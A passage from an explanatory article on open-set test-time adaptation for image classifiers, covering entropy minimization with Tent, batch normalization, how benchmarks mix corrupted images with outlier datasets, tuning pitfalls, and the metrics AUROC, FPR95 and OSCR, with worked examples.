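# Outliers in test-time adaptation: why they mislead entropy minimization, and how methods are tested against them

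## Test-time adaptation and the problem of unknown classes

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model during deployment, using only the unlabeled inputs that arrive. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained on clear photographs loses accuracy when the lens gets dirty or the weather worsens, and nobody is available to label the new pictures. The operator may not have the training data either. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons why a developer might ship a model without it. In that case, an adaptation method has only the trained model, which the literature calls the source model, and the stream of test inputs.

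A driving system might use a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, sidewalk or car. If its training images show dry streets, snow changes how the cars look but not which class they belong to, and an adaptive network can adjust its internal calibration to the whiter, flatter images. But if a garbage truck appears and the training data had no class for garbage trucks, the network still assigns every pixel of the truck to one of the classes it has. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows real examples of this, though not in snow. A network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving scenes, and then adapted to BDD-100K, another driving dataset, labeled guardrails in one scene and a garbage truck in another as road.

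### Changed appearance and new classes

Snow is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal definition. For an image x with class y, where P_S and P_T are the probabilities in the training (source) and test (target) data, covariate shift means that P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x) while P_S(y|x) = P_T(y|x). The mix of images has changed, but a given image would still get the same label. The garbage truck is an example of semantic shift, in which the test data contain classes that the training data lacked.

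The two can occur separately, together or not at all, which gives four combinations. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) list these in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, and much of the later literature uses their abbreviations, in which "cs" stands for "covariate-shifted".

| | Class in the training set | Class not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | Car on a dry street (ID) | Garbage truck on a dry street (OOD) |
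| Shifted appearance | Car in snow (csID) | Garbage truck in snow (csOOD) |

Known-class samples are test inputs from the left column, and outliers are test inputs from the right. Adaptation research is mostly about the bottom row, because snow affects every object in view, whether or not its class is known. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* with the example of a car in fog, which obscures both familiar vehicles and unfamiliar obstacles.

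The abbreviation OOD, for "out-of-distribution", causes much confusion because it has two meanings. Gao and colleagues point out that researchers who work on detecting unusual inputs use it for new classes, while those who work on generalization use it for new appearances. A car in snow is out-of-distribution in the second sense, and adaptation is meant to help with such inputs.

### Softmax, entropy and batch normalization

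A classifier's last layer produces one raw score z_c for each class c, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are all positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and many papers call that probability the classifier's confidence.

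Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

With three classes, a confident prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of about 0.39 in natural-log units, and an uncertain prediction of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has about 1.08. The maximum is log 3, about 1.10, when all three classes are equally likely. The formula uses no labels, so anyone can compute entropy on live data. Wang and colleagues chose it because, on corrupted images, their lower-entropy predictions were wrong less often and heavier corruption produced higher entropy. Entropy minimization, the update at the center of this literature, changes the model to lower the entropy of its predictions.

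Batch normalization is the part of the network where most of these updates happen. Inside an image network each layer computes many channels, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place. A batch-normalization layer rescales every channel in two stages. It first subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, and then it multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

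x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, and then x′ = γx̄ + β

The mean and variance are the normalization statistics. In ordinary use, they come from the training data and stay fixed. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters.

Frozen statistics fit badly after a covariate shift. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and snow moves it to mean 5 and standard deviation 2. A value of 7 is now only one standard deviation above the mean, but the old statistics put it five above, so the layers above receive inputs unlike those in training. Recomputing μ and σ on the test images corrects this mismatch without labels. However, it assumes that the test images are a fair sample of the data the network should be calibrated to, and any outliers in the batch also affect μ and σ.

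### One step of Tent

Tent, by Wang and colleagues, combines the two ideas, and most later methods build on it or are compared with it. Before it starts, Tent discards the normalization statistics from training and freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the total. A batch of test images then goes through the following steps.

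1. The images pass forward through the network. At each normalization layer in turn, Tent computes μ and σ from the current batch and normalizes with them.
2. Softmax gives class probabilities for each image, and the system issues its predictions.
3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the batch of B images: L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i).
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of L with respect to every γ and β, and the optimizer moves them a small step in the direction that lowers L.
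5. The next batch arrives, and the network processes it with the new γ and β.

The order of these steps matters when interpreting results, because the model makes its predictions for a batch before the gradient step. Those predictions use the updated statistics, but the new scales and shifts only take effect on the next batch, unless the model runs a second forward pass.

Besides smoothing, averaging entropy over a batch helps avoid a trivial solution. Entropy on a single image can be minimized by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads. Wang and colleagues rely on shared parameters to prevent this, since one set of scales and shifts (γ and β) has to serve every image in the batch. They update only γ and β, and in their experiments, updating all the parameters never improved on the source model.

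The results from 2020 explain why the recipe caught on. The main test used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with synthetic noise, blur and weather added. At the heaviest corruption, the source model got 40.8% of the images wrong. New normalization statistics alone cut that to 17.3%, and Tent reached 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the statistics. Both methods adapted on the whole test set before predicting. On ImageNet-C, which has a thousand classes, the models adapted as they predicted. The entropy step mattered more there, reducing the error from 49.9% with new statistics alone to 44.0%. Tent also helped on road scenes. For a network trained on video game images and tested on Cityscapes, it raised intersection-over-union, a measure of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 28.8% to 35.8%.

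Tent also clearly failed in one case. It raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on photographs of house numbers. All the test images belonged to known classes, but the source model was wrong too often to begin with, and making wrong predictions more confident does not correct them. Entropy minimization needs confident predictions to tend to be correct. Predictions for outliers are always wrong, however confident, because outliers belong to none of the classes the model can predict.

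### Two jobs for one classifier

When the stream contains outliers, a deployed system must classify known-class samples correctly despite the covariate shift and reject the outliers, meaning that it declines to classify them. In *STAMP*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the purpose of rejection with a vehicle that can flag an unknown object and have a human take over, instead of assigning the object to a known class and driving on.

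A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", and its probabilities must add up to one across the known classes, whatever the image. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), it gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It gives the same probabilities for an image that matches no class well and has logits (−8, −9, −10). Any information in the low logits about the poor match is lost.

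That is a property of softmax, not of classifiers in general. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, point to the sigmoid function, which converts each logit to a probability separately, so all the probabilities can be low at once. For the second set of logits above, every sigmoid output would be below 0.001.

Another possible fix, adding an explicit "unknown" class, requires training on examples of outliers. Adaptation methods start from a model that is already trained, and Yu and colleagues note that detectors needing special training do not fit that situation.

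The usual solution is to give each input an outlier score, which should be higher for outliers. The system rejects an input when its score reaches a threshold and otherwise keeps the predicted class. Yu and colleagues use entropy as the score. Li and Shelhamer test both entropy and one minus the highest probability. These scores work only if the model is less confident when it classifies unfamiliar objects.

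Covariate shift makes uncertainty less reliable for detecting outliers. Hu and colleagues observe that under severe shifts, a model can be uncertain about known-class samples and confident about some outliers, so it may well be less certain about a car in a blizzard than about a garbage truck in light snow. Tent can add to the problem because it lowers the entropy of every input in the batch, outliers included, which can reduce the difference that the outlier score depends on.

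Gong and colleagues review two older lines of research that come close to this problem without solving it. Out-of-distribution detection tries to spot inputs unlike the training data, but it assumes a fixed model, and test-time adaptation changes the model with every batch. Open-set domain adaptation allows for unknown classes in the new data, but it needs both the labeled training data and a large collection of test data together before deployment.

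### How the setting got its names

In 2023, three groups put unwanted inputs into the test stream, and each gave the setting a different name. Lee and colleagues called theirs "open-set" test-time adaptation and claimed to be the first to address it. Half of each batch was known-class samples and half was outliers, with the same corruption applied to both. Their main results score only the known-class samples, so the error rates measure how well the classifier handles those samples when outliers disturb the update.

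Li, Xu and colleagues presented an "open-world" version at the same conference, in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, so the claim to be first is debatable. They write "training" where others write "adaptation", but the procedure is still an update on unlabeled test batches. Their vocabulary can confuse readers who compare papers. They call known-class samples with a covariate shift "weak OOD" and outliers "strong OOD", which includes random noise as well as new classes. Rejection is part of the task from the start. Since a strong OOD input can be anything, Li and colleagues see little sense in sorting such inputs into new categories, and they use one reject option for all of them.

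Gong and colleagues avoided the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) because it also describes the corrupted images that a model is supposed to adapt to. They instead called a sample "noisy" if it falls outside the data the model should adapt to. This is the broadest of the definitions, covering unfamiliar objects, random noise, and images that an attacker has manipulated to spoil the adaptation. Their examples include a flamingo in the road and a fallen leaf stuck to the lens. They report accuracy on the known-class samples but no results on rejecting noisy ones.

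In 2024, Yu and colleagues made outlier detection an explicit part of the task, which they called "outlier-aware" test-time adaptation. Their system must return a prediction and an outlier score for every input, and whoever deploys it chooses the score threshold to suit the risk. They say that, in earlier work, Lee and Gong looked only at accuracy on known classes, while Li and colleagues gave only a yes-or-no verdict on each input. The first criticism is a little unfair to Lee and colleagues, who ran a side experiment on how well changes in confidence separate outliers from correctly classified samples. The second is a fair description of the output, although the method of Li and colleagues computes a score internally and then sets the threshold itself.

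The names overlap heavily, and the differences that affect results are smaller and easy to miss. One is whether the outliers are corrupted too. Gao and colleagues describe open-world outliers as clean and open-set outliers as corrupted, and they use the corrupted kind because they consider it more realistic and harder to separate. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since Li and colleagues also give corrupted photographs of unfamiliar objects as an example of strong OOD. The other difference is whether researchers check how well a method rejects outliers. A method can look good on this measure in one paper and not be tested on it in another.

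"Open-set" is the term in all three of the 2026 papers that bear on the definition, and it now includes rejection. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, write the stream at time t as a mixture:

p_t(x) = (1 − π_t) p_t^id(x) + π_t p_t^ood(x)

The first component supplies known-class samples and the second supplies outliers, both under covariate shift, and π_t is the outlier share. All three may change over time, and the system must classify the known-class samples and reject the outliers using only unlabeled inputs. Most experiments have used simpler conditions. Li and Shelhamer note that the usual setup keeps the outlier share the same in every batch, whereas a real camera might record no outliers for an hour and then a whole batch of them.

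## How the evaluation mixes corrupted benchmarks with outlier datasets

Researchers rarely have a real stream of images with every unfamiliar object labeled, so they build a test stream from existing datasets. They take known-class samples from a benchmark of corrupted images and outliers from an unrelated dataset. Most studies since 2023 follow roughly this procedure.

1. Choose a corrupted benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Its makers took the ordinary test images of a dataset and applied 15 synthetic corruptions: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five severities, and nearly all the experiments use level 5, the heaviest.
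2. Choose an outlier dataset whose classes the source model never learned.
3. Run the same corruption code on the outliers, at the same severity.
4. Mix the two sets so that outliers make up a fixed share of the stream.
5. Feed the mixture to the model in batches, one corruption at a time. The model adapts as it goes, and the researchers record a predicted class and an outlier score for every input.
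6. Use the labels, which the model never saw, to compute accuracy on the known-class samples and to check how well the scores separate them from the outliers.

The corruptions vary widely in difficulty. Before any adaptation, Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 90.3% of the images correctly when only the brightness changed, but 24.2% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white ones. Papers usually report the average over all 15 corruptions.

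CIFAR-10-C applies each of its 15 corruptions to the same 10,000 test images, so a model that runs through the whole benchmark without a reset sees every photograph 15 times. Lee and colleagues point out a related leak in EATA, an earlier adaptation method. EATA estimates before deployment which parameters are important and should change little. Its developers used clean test images for this estimate, and the same images later appear in corrupted form, so Lee and colleagues used training images instead.

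### Why the outliers carry the same corruption

If the stream combined noisy photographs of cars with clean photographs of house numbers, a detector could separate the two by measuring the noise, without recognizing cars or digits. Corrupting both sets, as Lee and colleagues did, prevents this. Yu and colleagues also corrupt both sets, to keep the covariate shift consistent between them.

Clean outliers could also make the task harder. Noisy cars might get higher entropy than clean house numbers, and the detector would then fail largely because of the noise rather than the classes. Either way, the result would mix the effects of a changed appearance and a new class.

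According to Gao and colleagues, the open-world benchmark of Li, Xu and colleagues uses clean outliers, which matters when others rerun the open-world method under the newer protocol. When Yu and colleagues tested the method with corrupted scene photographs as outliers, it reached only 9.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, half the 18.2% that the source model reached without adapting. The corrupted outliers may have contributed to the low accuracy, but Yu and colleagues also chose their own learning rate and loss weight for the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

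Using the same corruption code doesn't guarantee equally corrupted images either, because resizing an image after corrupting it can weaken the corruption. Lee and colleagues shrink their outliers to 64×64 pixels to match the known-class images, and Yu and colleagues shrink one of their outlier sets to 32×32. Adding independent noise to a 256×256 image and then shrinking it to 64×64 by averaging each 4×4 block cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so the outliers would be visibly cleaner than the known-class samples. Neither paper specifies the order, but the setup instructions in a re-uploaded copy of the STAMP code, listed as Ecosyste.ms' *039-stamp-outlier-aware-test-time-adaptation-with-stable-memory-replay*, name a folder "LSUN_resize-C". This suggests that Yu and colleagues resized first, which is the safer order.

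In one 2026 experiment, Li and Shelhamer shift only the known classes, not the outliers. The known-class samples come from ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes as cartoons, paintings, sculptures and toys, and the outliers come from ImageNet-O, a set of ordinary photographs. The source model learned from photographs, so it could easily be more confident about an unfamiliar object in a photograph than about a familiar one in a cartoon. The erratic results fit this explanation. AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random known-class sample, ranges from 26% to 78% across the methods, where 50% is chance. A value of 26% means that the method usually scored the outliers as more familiar than the known-class samples.

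### Which datasets are paired

The early papers used house numbers as outliers for small images and unfamiliar objects as outliers for larger ones. In 2024, Yu and colleagues added scenes and textures. *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, by Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues, uses both scenes and textures with three smaller benchmarks. It follows the setup of *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2025 paper by Byung-Joon Lee and colleagues.

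| Paper | Year | Outliers for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | Outliers for larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | SVHN-C | ImageNet-O-C (with TinyImageNet-C) |
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | SVHN-C | ImageNet-O-C (with TinyImageNet-C and ImageNet-C) |
| Yu and colleagues | 2024 | Noise, SVHN-C, LSUN-C, TinyImageNet-C | Places365-C, Textures-C (with ImageNet-C) |
| Li and Shelhamer | 2026 | SVHN-C, CIFAR-100-C (CIFAR-10-C only) | ImageNet-O-C, Textures-C (with ImageNet-C) |
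| Rafi and colleagues | 2026 | Places365-C, Textures-C | Places365-C, Textures-C (with TinyImageNet-C) |

TinyImageNet, a set of small images from 200 of the ImageNet classes, supplies known-class samples in some papers and outliers in another, so a reader can't tell its role from the name alone.

Places365 contains photographs of scenes such as kitchens, streets and harbors. Yu and colleagues describe it as having over 10 million images in more than 400 categories, but those figures fit the whole Places database better. This version has 365 categories, which is where its name comes from.

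Textures has 5,640 images in 47 categories, an average of 120 per category. The categories describe surfaces, and Li and Shelhamer give cracked mud, porous sponge and veined leaves as examples. They treat Textures-C as far from ImageNet because recognizing a pattern is a different task from recognizing an object.

As a closer alternative, Yu and colleagues use ImageNet-O, which contains object classes that are missing from ImageNet but resemble ImageNet classes. Garlic bread, for example, resembles the hot dog class. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and LSUN is another collection of scenes. Yu and colleagues do not describe how they generated their Noise set. They list it without the "-C", so it apparently gets no further corruption.

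When outliers come from a second dataset, a model may pick up on framing or traces of resizing as well as on the class, because different people collected and processed the images. Corrupting both datasets doesn't remove these differences. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in one experiment by treating eight CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other two as outliers, and by splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 and 20 classes in the same way. All ten methods in their comparison, including the unadapted source model, had an AUROC between 61.5% and 69.4% on CIFAR-10-C. With LSUN-C as the outliers, the best method reached 86.3%. Some of that gap must come from the classes, since a held-out animal is more like the known animals than a bedroom is. The split can't show how much comes from the way people collected the datasets.

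### Too few outliers to fill the stream

A stream with N known-class samples and an outlier share of s needs N × s / (1 − s) outliers. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 known-class samples per corruption, so a 20% share takes 2,500 outliers and a 50% share takes 10,000. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images, which is more than enough for either.

ImageNet-C is a bigger problem because it has 50,000 images per corruption. Making outliers 20% of the samples requires 12,500 of them, and Textures has less than half that many. Yu and colleagues would have to either show each texture about 2.2 times under every corruption or use each texture once and cut the known-class samples to 22,560. At the 50% share that Li and Shelhamer use, each texture would appear almost nine times. ImageNet-O has only 2,000 images, so each would appear 25 times in a full ImageNet-C run at that share.

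It isn't clear which solution Yu and colleagues chose. Their paper states that the 8:2 ratio holds throughout the experiments but not how Textures fills its part. The instructions listed on Ecosyste.ms have users generate the corrupted outlier sets themselves and don't explain this either. The source model has the same 18.2% accuracy whether the outliers come from Places365-C or Textures-C. Because a frozen model's accuracy depends only on the known-class samples, this is weak evidence that both streams contained the same ones, though a large random subset could also have produced the same rounded figure. If both streams contained all 50,000 known-class samples, either the textures repeated or the true outlier share was about 10%.

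Repetition may make outliers harder to detect. By the time an image returns, an adapting model has already trained on it, and that update may have lowered the image's entropy. Repetition also makes the sample look larger than it is. Showing 2,000 images 25 times each gives 50,000 outlier scores, but these contain much less independent information than scores from 50,000 different images.

### Settings that differ between papers

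Results from two papers may not be comparable even when both use the same pair of datasets. The table below gives the main settings of the four papers that describe their setup most fully.

| | Lee and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Li and Shelhamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier share | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Batch size | 200; 64 on ImageNet-C | 200; 64 on ImageNet-C | 64 | 200; 64 on ImageNet-C |
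| Model between corruptions | Never reset | Never reset | Not stated | Reset on CIFAR-10-C, not on ImageNet-C |
| Source model for CIFAR | WideResNet-40-2, trained with AugMix | WideResNet-40-2, trained with AugMix | ResNet-18, standard training | WideResNet, trained with AugMix |
| Source model for ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, trained with AugMix | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, standard training |
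| Outlier score | None in the main results | Energy | Entropy | Entropy, or one minus the top probability |

The source model probably makes the most visible difference between papers. AugMix is a training procedure that blends several altered versions of each image, which makes the model more resistant to corruption before adaptation. A frozen model's accuracy helps identify the setup, because two papers that use the same model and the same known-class images should report the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C it is 81.7% for Lee and colleagues and for Gao and colleagues, but 57.3% for Yu and colleagues. On ImageNet-C the AugMix model of Gao and colleagues starts at 28.2%, compared with 18.2% for the standard model. An adapted accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10-C would therefore be a large improvement for Yu and colleagues but a decline for the other two groups.

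Li and Shelhamer seem to have misnamed their CIFAR model. They call it WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network than the 40-2 version, but its accuracy of 81.74% is within a hundredth of a point of the figure from Gao and colleagues, and the AUROC on SVHN-C is 77.89% in both papers. The two groups almost certainly used the same model. The matching AUROC suggests that Li and Shelhamer also used the energy score for that comparison, not one of the two scores in the table. The energy score uses the raw logits, so it keeps the information about their overall level that softmax loses.

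Outlier amounts are easy to misread because papers report them differently. Gao and colleagues vary the number of outliers per known-class sample from 0.2 to 1.0. A ratio of 0.2 means one outlier for every five known-class samples, so outliers make up 16.7% of the samples, not 20%. Yu and colleagues vary the outlier share itself, from 5% to 50%. Li and Shelhamer also test shares of 25% and 75%, as well as streams in which whole batches contain only outliers.

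Runs that reset the model start each corruption from the source model, which limits accumulated damage. Continual runs carry the adapted model forward from one corruption to the next. Lee and colleagues use the longest continual runs, repeating the 15 corruptions for 50 rounds on the smaller benchmarks, so the model processes the same known-class photographs 750 times. They also report results after one round, so it's important to check which results a later paper quotes.

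Yu and colleagues don't state whether they reset the model between corruptions, but their learning-rate schedule makes it seem much more likely that they do. STAMP shrinks its update step along a cosine curve that reaches zero after T batches, and they set T to 150 for the CIFAR benchmarks and 750 for ImageNet-C. At 64 images per batch, the known-class samples of a single corruption take about 156 batches on CIFAR and 781 on ImageNet-C, so the schedule lasts about as long as one corruption. Without resets, the step would reach zero before the end of the first corruption and then rise again, since a cosine is periodic, which would defeat the schedule's purpose. The close match also makes it seem much more likely that they use all 50,000 ImageNet-C images.

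### How researchers choose the settings

Every method has hyperparameters to set before the test, such as the learning rate or a threshold for trusting a prediction. People who use a method in the field have no labels for choosing these values, but researchers do, and some of their choices depend on the test data.

Yu and colleagues say in their main text that they searched for settings on a validation set. According to their appendix, they tuned each method's settings for the best H-score (the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC) on images with Gaussian noise, mixed with Noise outliers, and kept those settings for all the other corruptions and outlier datasets. But the combination of Gaussian noise and Noise outliers is also part of their CIFAR test, which covers 15 corruptions with four outlier datasets each.

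A quarter of the 60 test conditions use Noise outliers, and on CIFAR-10-C these account for most of STAMP's advantage in detecting outliers. Yu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 80.9% for STAMP, 5.1 points ahead of the next method. Without the Noise results, STAMP averages 80.1%, less than one point ahead of CoTTA, an earlier adaptation method that averages 79.4%. On CIFAR-100-C, STAMP's lead falls much less, from 7.3 points to about 5.6.

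This doesn't prove that tuning caused the large gains on Noise. STAMP may be good at detecting random patterns, and the competing methods went through the same search. But a method with more settings can be fitted more closely to the tuning condition, and Yu and colleagues tuned STAMP's learning rate, entropy threshold and decay schedule length, while they list only a learning rate for Tent. Their ImageNet-C results are less affected because Noise isn't among the outliers there, although Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions.

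The results of Gao and colleagues raise a different concern, that they may have chosen the two weights in their loss function after seeing the test results. One weight controls how strongly the update raises the entropy of suspected outliers, and the other controls how strongly it spreads predictions across the classes. They report CIFAR-100-C results for four values of each weight, with two variants of their method, each added to three existing methods. In all six combinations, the result in their main comparison has the best OSCR from these trials, or ties for it. (OSCR combines correct classification with the rejection of outliers.) They don't explain how they chose the weights, but choosing them after seeing the test results would produce this pattern. The choice can matter a lot, since in one combination OSCR fell from 57.3% to 42.4% as the second weight rose from 0.1 to 1.0.

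Li and Shelhamer are more careful about this. They tune once on the 15 test corruptions, as an optimistic upper limit, and once on four corruptions outside the test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Both procedures selected the same thresholds, so the optimistic results are also realistic. This suggests that settings carry over from one synthetic corruption to another. It is weaker evidence that a threshold tuned on one kind of outlier, such as house numbers, will suit another, such as garbage trucks, because they describe holding out corruptions but not outlier datasets.

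### Known classes among the outliers

The evaluation depends on the outliers not belonging to any class the model was trained to recognize. An image counts as an outlier because it comes from the outlier dataset, and usually nobody checks what it shows. This is fine for some pairs of datasets. Li and Shelhamer note that the SVHN digits share no class with CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-O excludes the ImageNet classes by design.

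TinyImageNet is a poor source of outliers for CIFAR-10 because the two datasets share many categories. Of TinyImageNet's 200 classes, 19 (9.5% of the dataset) fall within CIFAR-10 classes: six breeds of dog, three kinds of cat, four birds, two frogs and four types of car. This count excludes doubtful cases such as the moving van, which could be considered a truck. A model that confidently labels a golden retriever as a dog is right, but the evaluation penalizes it for failing to reject the image. CIFAR-100 also overlaps with TinyImageNet, since both have classes for lions, bees, cockroaches, chimpanzees and oranges.

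CIFAR-100 is a cleaner source of outliers for CIFAR-10, because its makers kept the classes of the two datasets separate. Some classes are still borderline, such as CIFAR-100's pickup truck, since the truck class in CIFAR-10 covers only large trucks. A model that labels a pickup as a truck counts as wrong, though most people would find that label reasonable.

Scenes are harder to judge because a photograph can contain many objects. Some Places365 categories, including dam, castle and volcano, match ImageNet classes directly. Others have no matching class, but their images often show objects that do, such as traffic lights and parked cars in a street scene. The same problem arises when Rafi and colleagues pair Places365 with CIFAR-10, because harbor scenes can contain ships and runway scenes can contain airplanes, which are both CIFAR-10 classes.

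Textures has fewer obvious conflicts with ImageNet, but it still has some. Its categories include "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", and ImageNet has classes for honeycombs and spider webs, although Li and Shelhamer describe the Textures images as having no semantic objects.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein studied this problem for ImageNet in *In or Out?* (2023) and found objects from known classes in many commonly used outlier datasets. Researchers can drop the conflicting categories or inspect the images one by one. Yu and colleagues don't mention doing either, and the setup instructions for their code link to the original Places365 and Textures pages without listing categories to leave out.

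A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the mislabeled outliers matter. Suppose that a fraction m of the outliers are really known-class samples, with outlier scores distributed like those of the other known-class samples. Each of them outranks a random known-class sample half the time. If A is the AUROC on the genuine outliers, the measured value is

A_measured = (1 − m) × A + m / 2

If m is 10%, a perfect detector would score only 95%, and a detector with a true score of 90% would score 86%. The gaps between methods would also shrink to 1 − m times their true size, but under this assumption their order would stay the same.

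On CIFAR-10-C, STAMP's measured AUROC is 74.9% with TinyImageNet-C outliers and 86.3% with LSUN-C outliers. With m at 9.5%, the formula gives about 77.5% for the genuine outliers in TinyImageNet-C, so the overlap would explain only a small part of the gap.

The assumption probably fails because the mislabeled images won't be typical known-class samples. If they're unusually clear pictures of dogs and cars, the model will be more confident about them than about most of CIFAR-10, and they'll lower the AUROC by more than the formula predicts. Improving a method's recognition of dogs could then lower its outlier detection score and change how the methods rank. The mislabeled images don't directly affect accuracy, since researchers compute it only on the known-class samples.

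## How accuracy and outlier separation are scored

Accuracy measures how often a model predicts the correct class, AUROC and FPR95 measure how well its outlier scores separate outliers from other inputs, and OSCR and the H-score combine classification and outlier separation. Papers differ in which of these metrics they report and which outlier scores they use, so the same method can rank first in one paper and in the middle of another.

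### Three outlier scores

The common outlier scores are all computed from the logits z_c or the softmax probabilities p_c. For each score u, a higher value means the sample is more likely to be an outlier.

- Top probability: u = 1 − max_c p_c
- Entropy: u = −Σ_c p_c log p_c
- Energy: u = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The top probability ignores how the model spreads the remaining probability. Suppose a ten-class model gives one image 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for cat, and another image 0.5 for dog with the other 0.5 split evenly among the remaining nine classes. The top probability is 0.5 both times, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first image, which probably shows a dog or cat, and 1.79 for the second, which could show anything.

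Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The logits (2, 1, 0) have an energy of −2.41 and (−8, −9, −10) have an energy of 7.59, but the other two scores are the same for both.

Gao and colleagues recomputed their CIFAR-100-C results with different outlier scores, and the choice of score mattered most for Tent, whose OSCR was 36.9% with the top probability and 42.2% with energy. They conclude that energy detects outliers better, but in their results CoTTA and a baseline that only recomputes the normalization statistics both did slightly better with the top probability. CoTTA also scores higher than OSTTA, the method of Lee and colleagues, with the top probability (49.4% to 49.1%) but lower with energy (49.0% to 51.4%).

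### Nine inputs, step by step

Suppose a test has nine inputs, and the system uses the top probability as its confidence. Five are known-class samples with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the model misclassifies the one at 0.70. The other four are outliers with confidences 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The system accepts an input when its confidence reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. As the threshold is lowered, the system accepts more inputs from both groups.

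| Accept at confidence of at least | Known-class samples accepted | Accepted and given the right class | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.15 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

The formulas use N known-class samples, with true classes y_i, predicted classes ŷ_i and outlier scores u_i, and M outliers with scores v_j. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false.

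**Accuracy** ignores the outliers and the threshold:

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i [ŷ_i = y_i]

Four of the five known-class samples get the right class, so accuracy is 80%.

**AUROC** compares every known-class sample with every outlier and counts the pairs in which the outlier has the higher outlier score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j [u_i < v_j]

There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a sample and an outlier. The samples at 0.95 and 0.90 have higher confidence than all four outliers, those at 0.70 and 0.60 have higher confidence than three, and the one at 0.40 has higher confidence than two. The sample therefore has the higher confidence in 16 of the 20 pairs, or 80%. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the second column of the table against the last. That area equals the share of pairs in which the sample has the higher confidence.

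**FPR95** fixes the threshold τ at the point where the system accepts 95% of the known-class samples, and reports how many outliers also get in:

FPR95 = (1/M) Σ_j [v_j ≤ τ]

The false positives in FPR95 are accepted outliers. With five known-class samples, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, which requires a threshold of 0.40. Two of the four outliers also pass that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%. Unlike the other metrics, FPR95 is better when it is lower.

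FPR95 depends heavily on the least confident known-class samples, since they determine the threshold. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 results on CIFAR-10-C, Tent had an AUROC of 65.4%, better than chance, but its FPR95 was 95.9%, close to the roughly 95% that random scores would give. Methods can also rank differently on the two metrics. OSTTA's AUROC was 5 points worse than the source model's, but its FPR95 was 2 points better.

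### OSCR and the H-score

OSCR stands for open-set classification rate, and the papers that use it credit a 2018 paper by Dhamija, Günther and Boult. Its curve plots the third column of the table against the last, so a known-class sample counts only if the system accepts it and gives it the right class. The area under the curve is again a count of pairs:

OSCR = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j [ŷ_i = y_i] [u_i < v_j]

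The misclassified sample at 0.70 now contributes nothing, which removes three pairs from the 16. OSCR is 13/20, or 65%.

OSCR can't exceed either accuracy or AUROC, because a pair counts in the formula only if the known-class sample is assigned the right class and ranks below the outlier. Accuracy is the share of pairs that meet the first condition, since every known-class sample appears in the same number of pairs. AUROC is the share that meet the second. OSCR also can't be lower than accuracy + AUROC − 100%, so in this example it has to lie between 60% and 80%.

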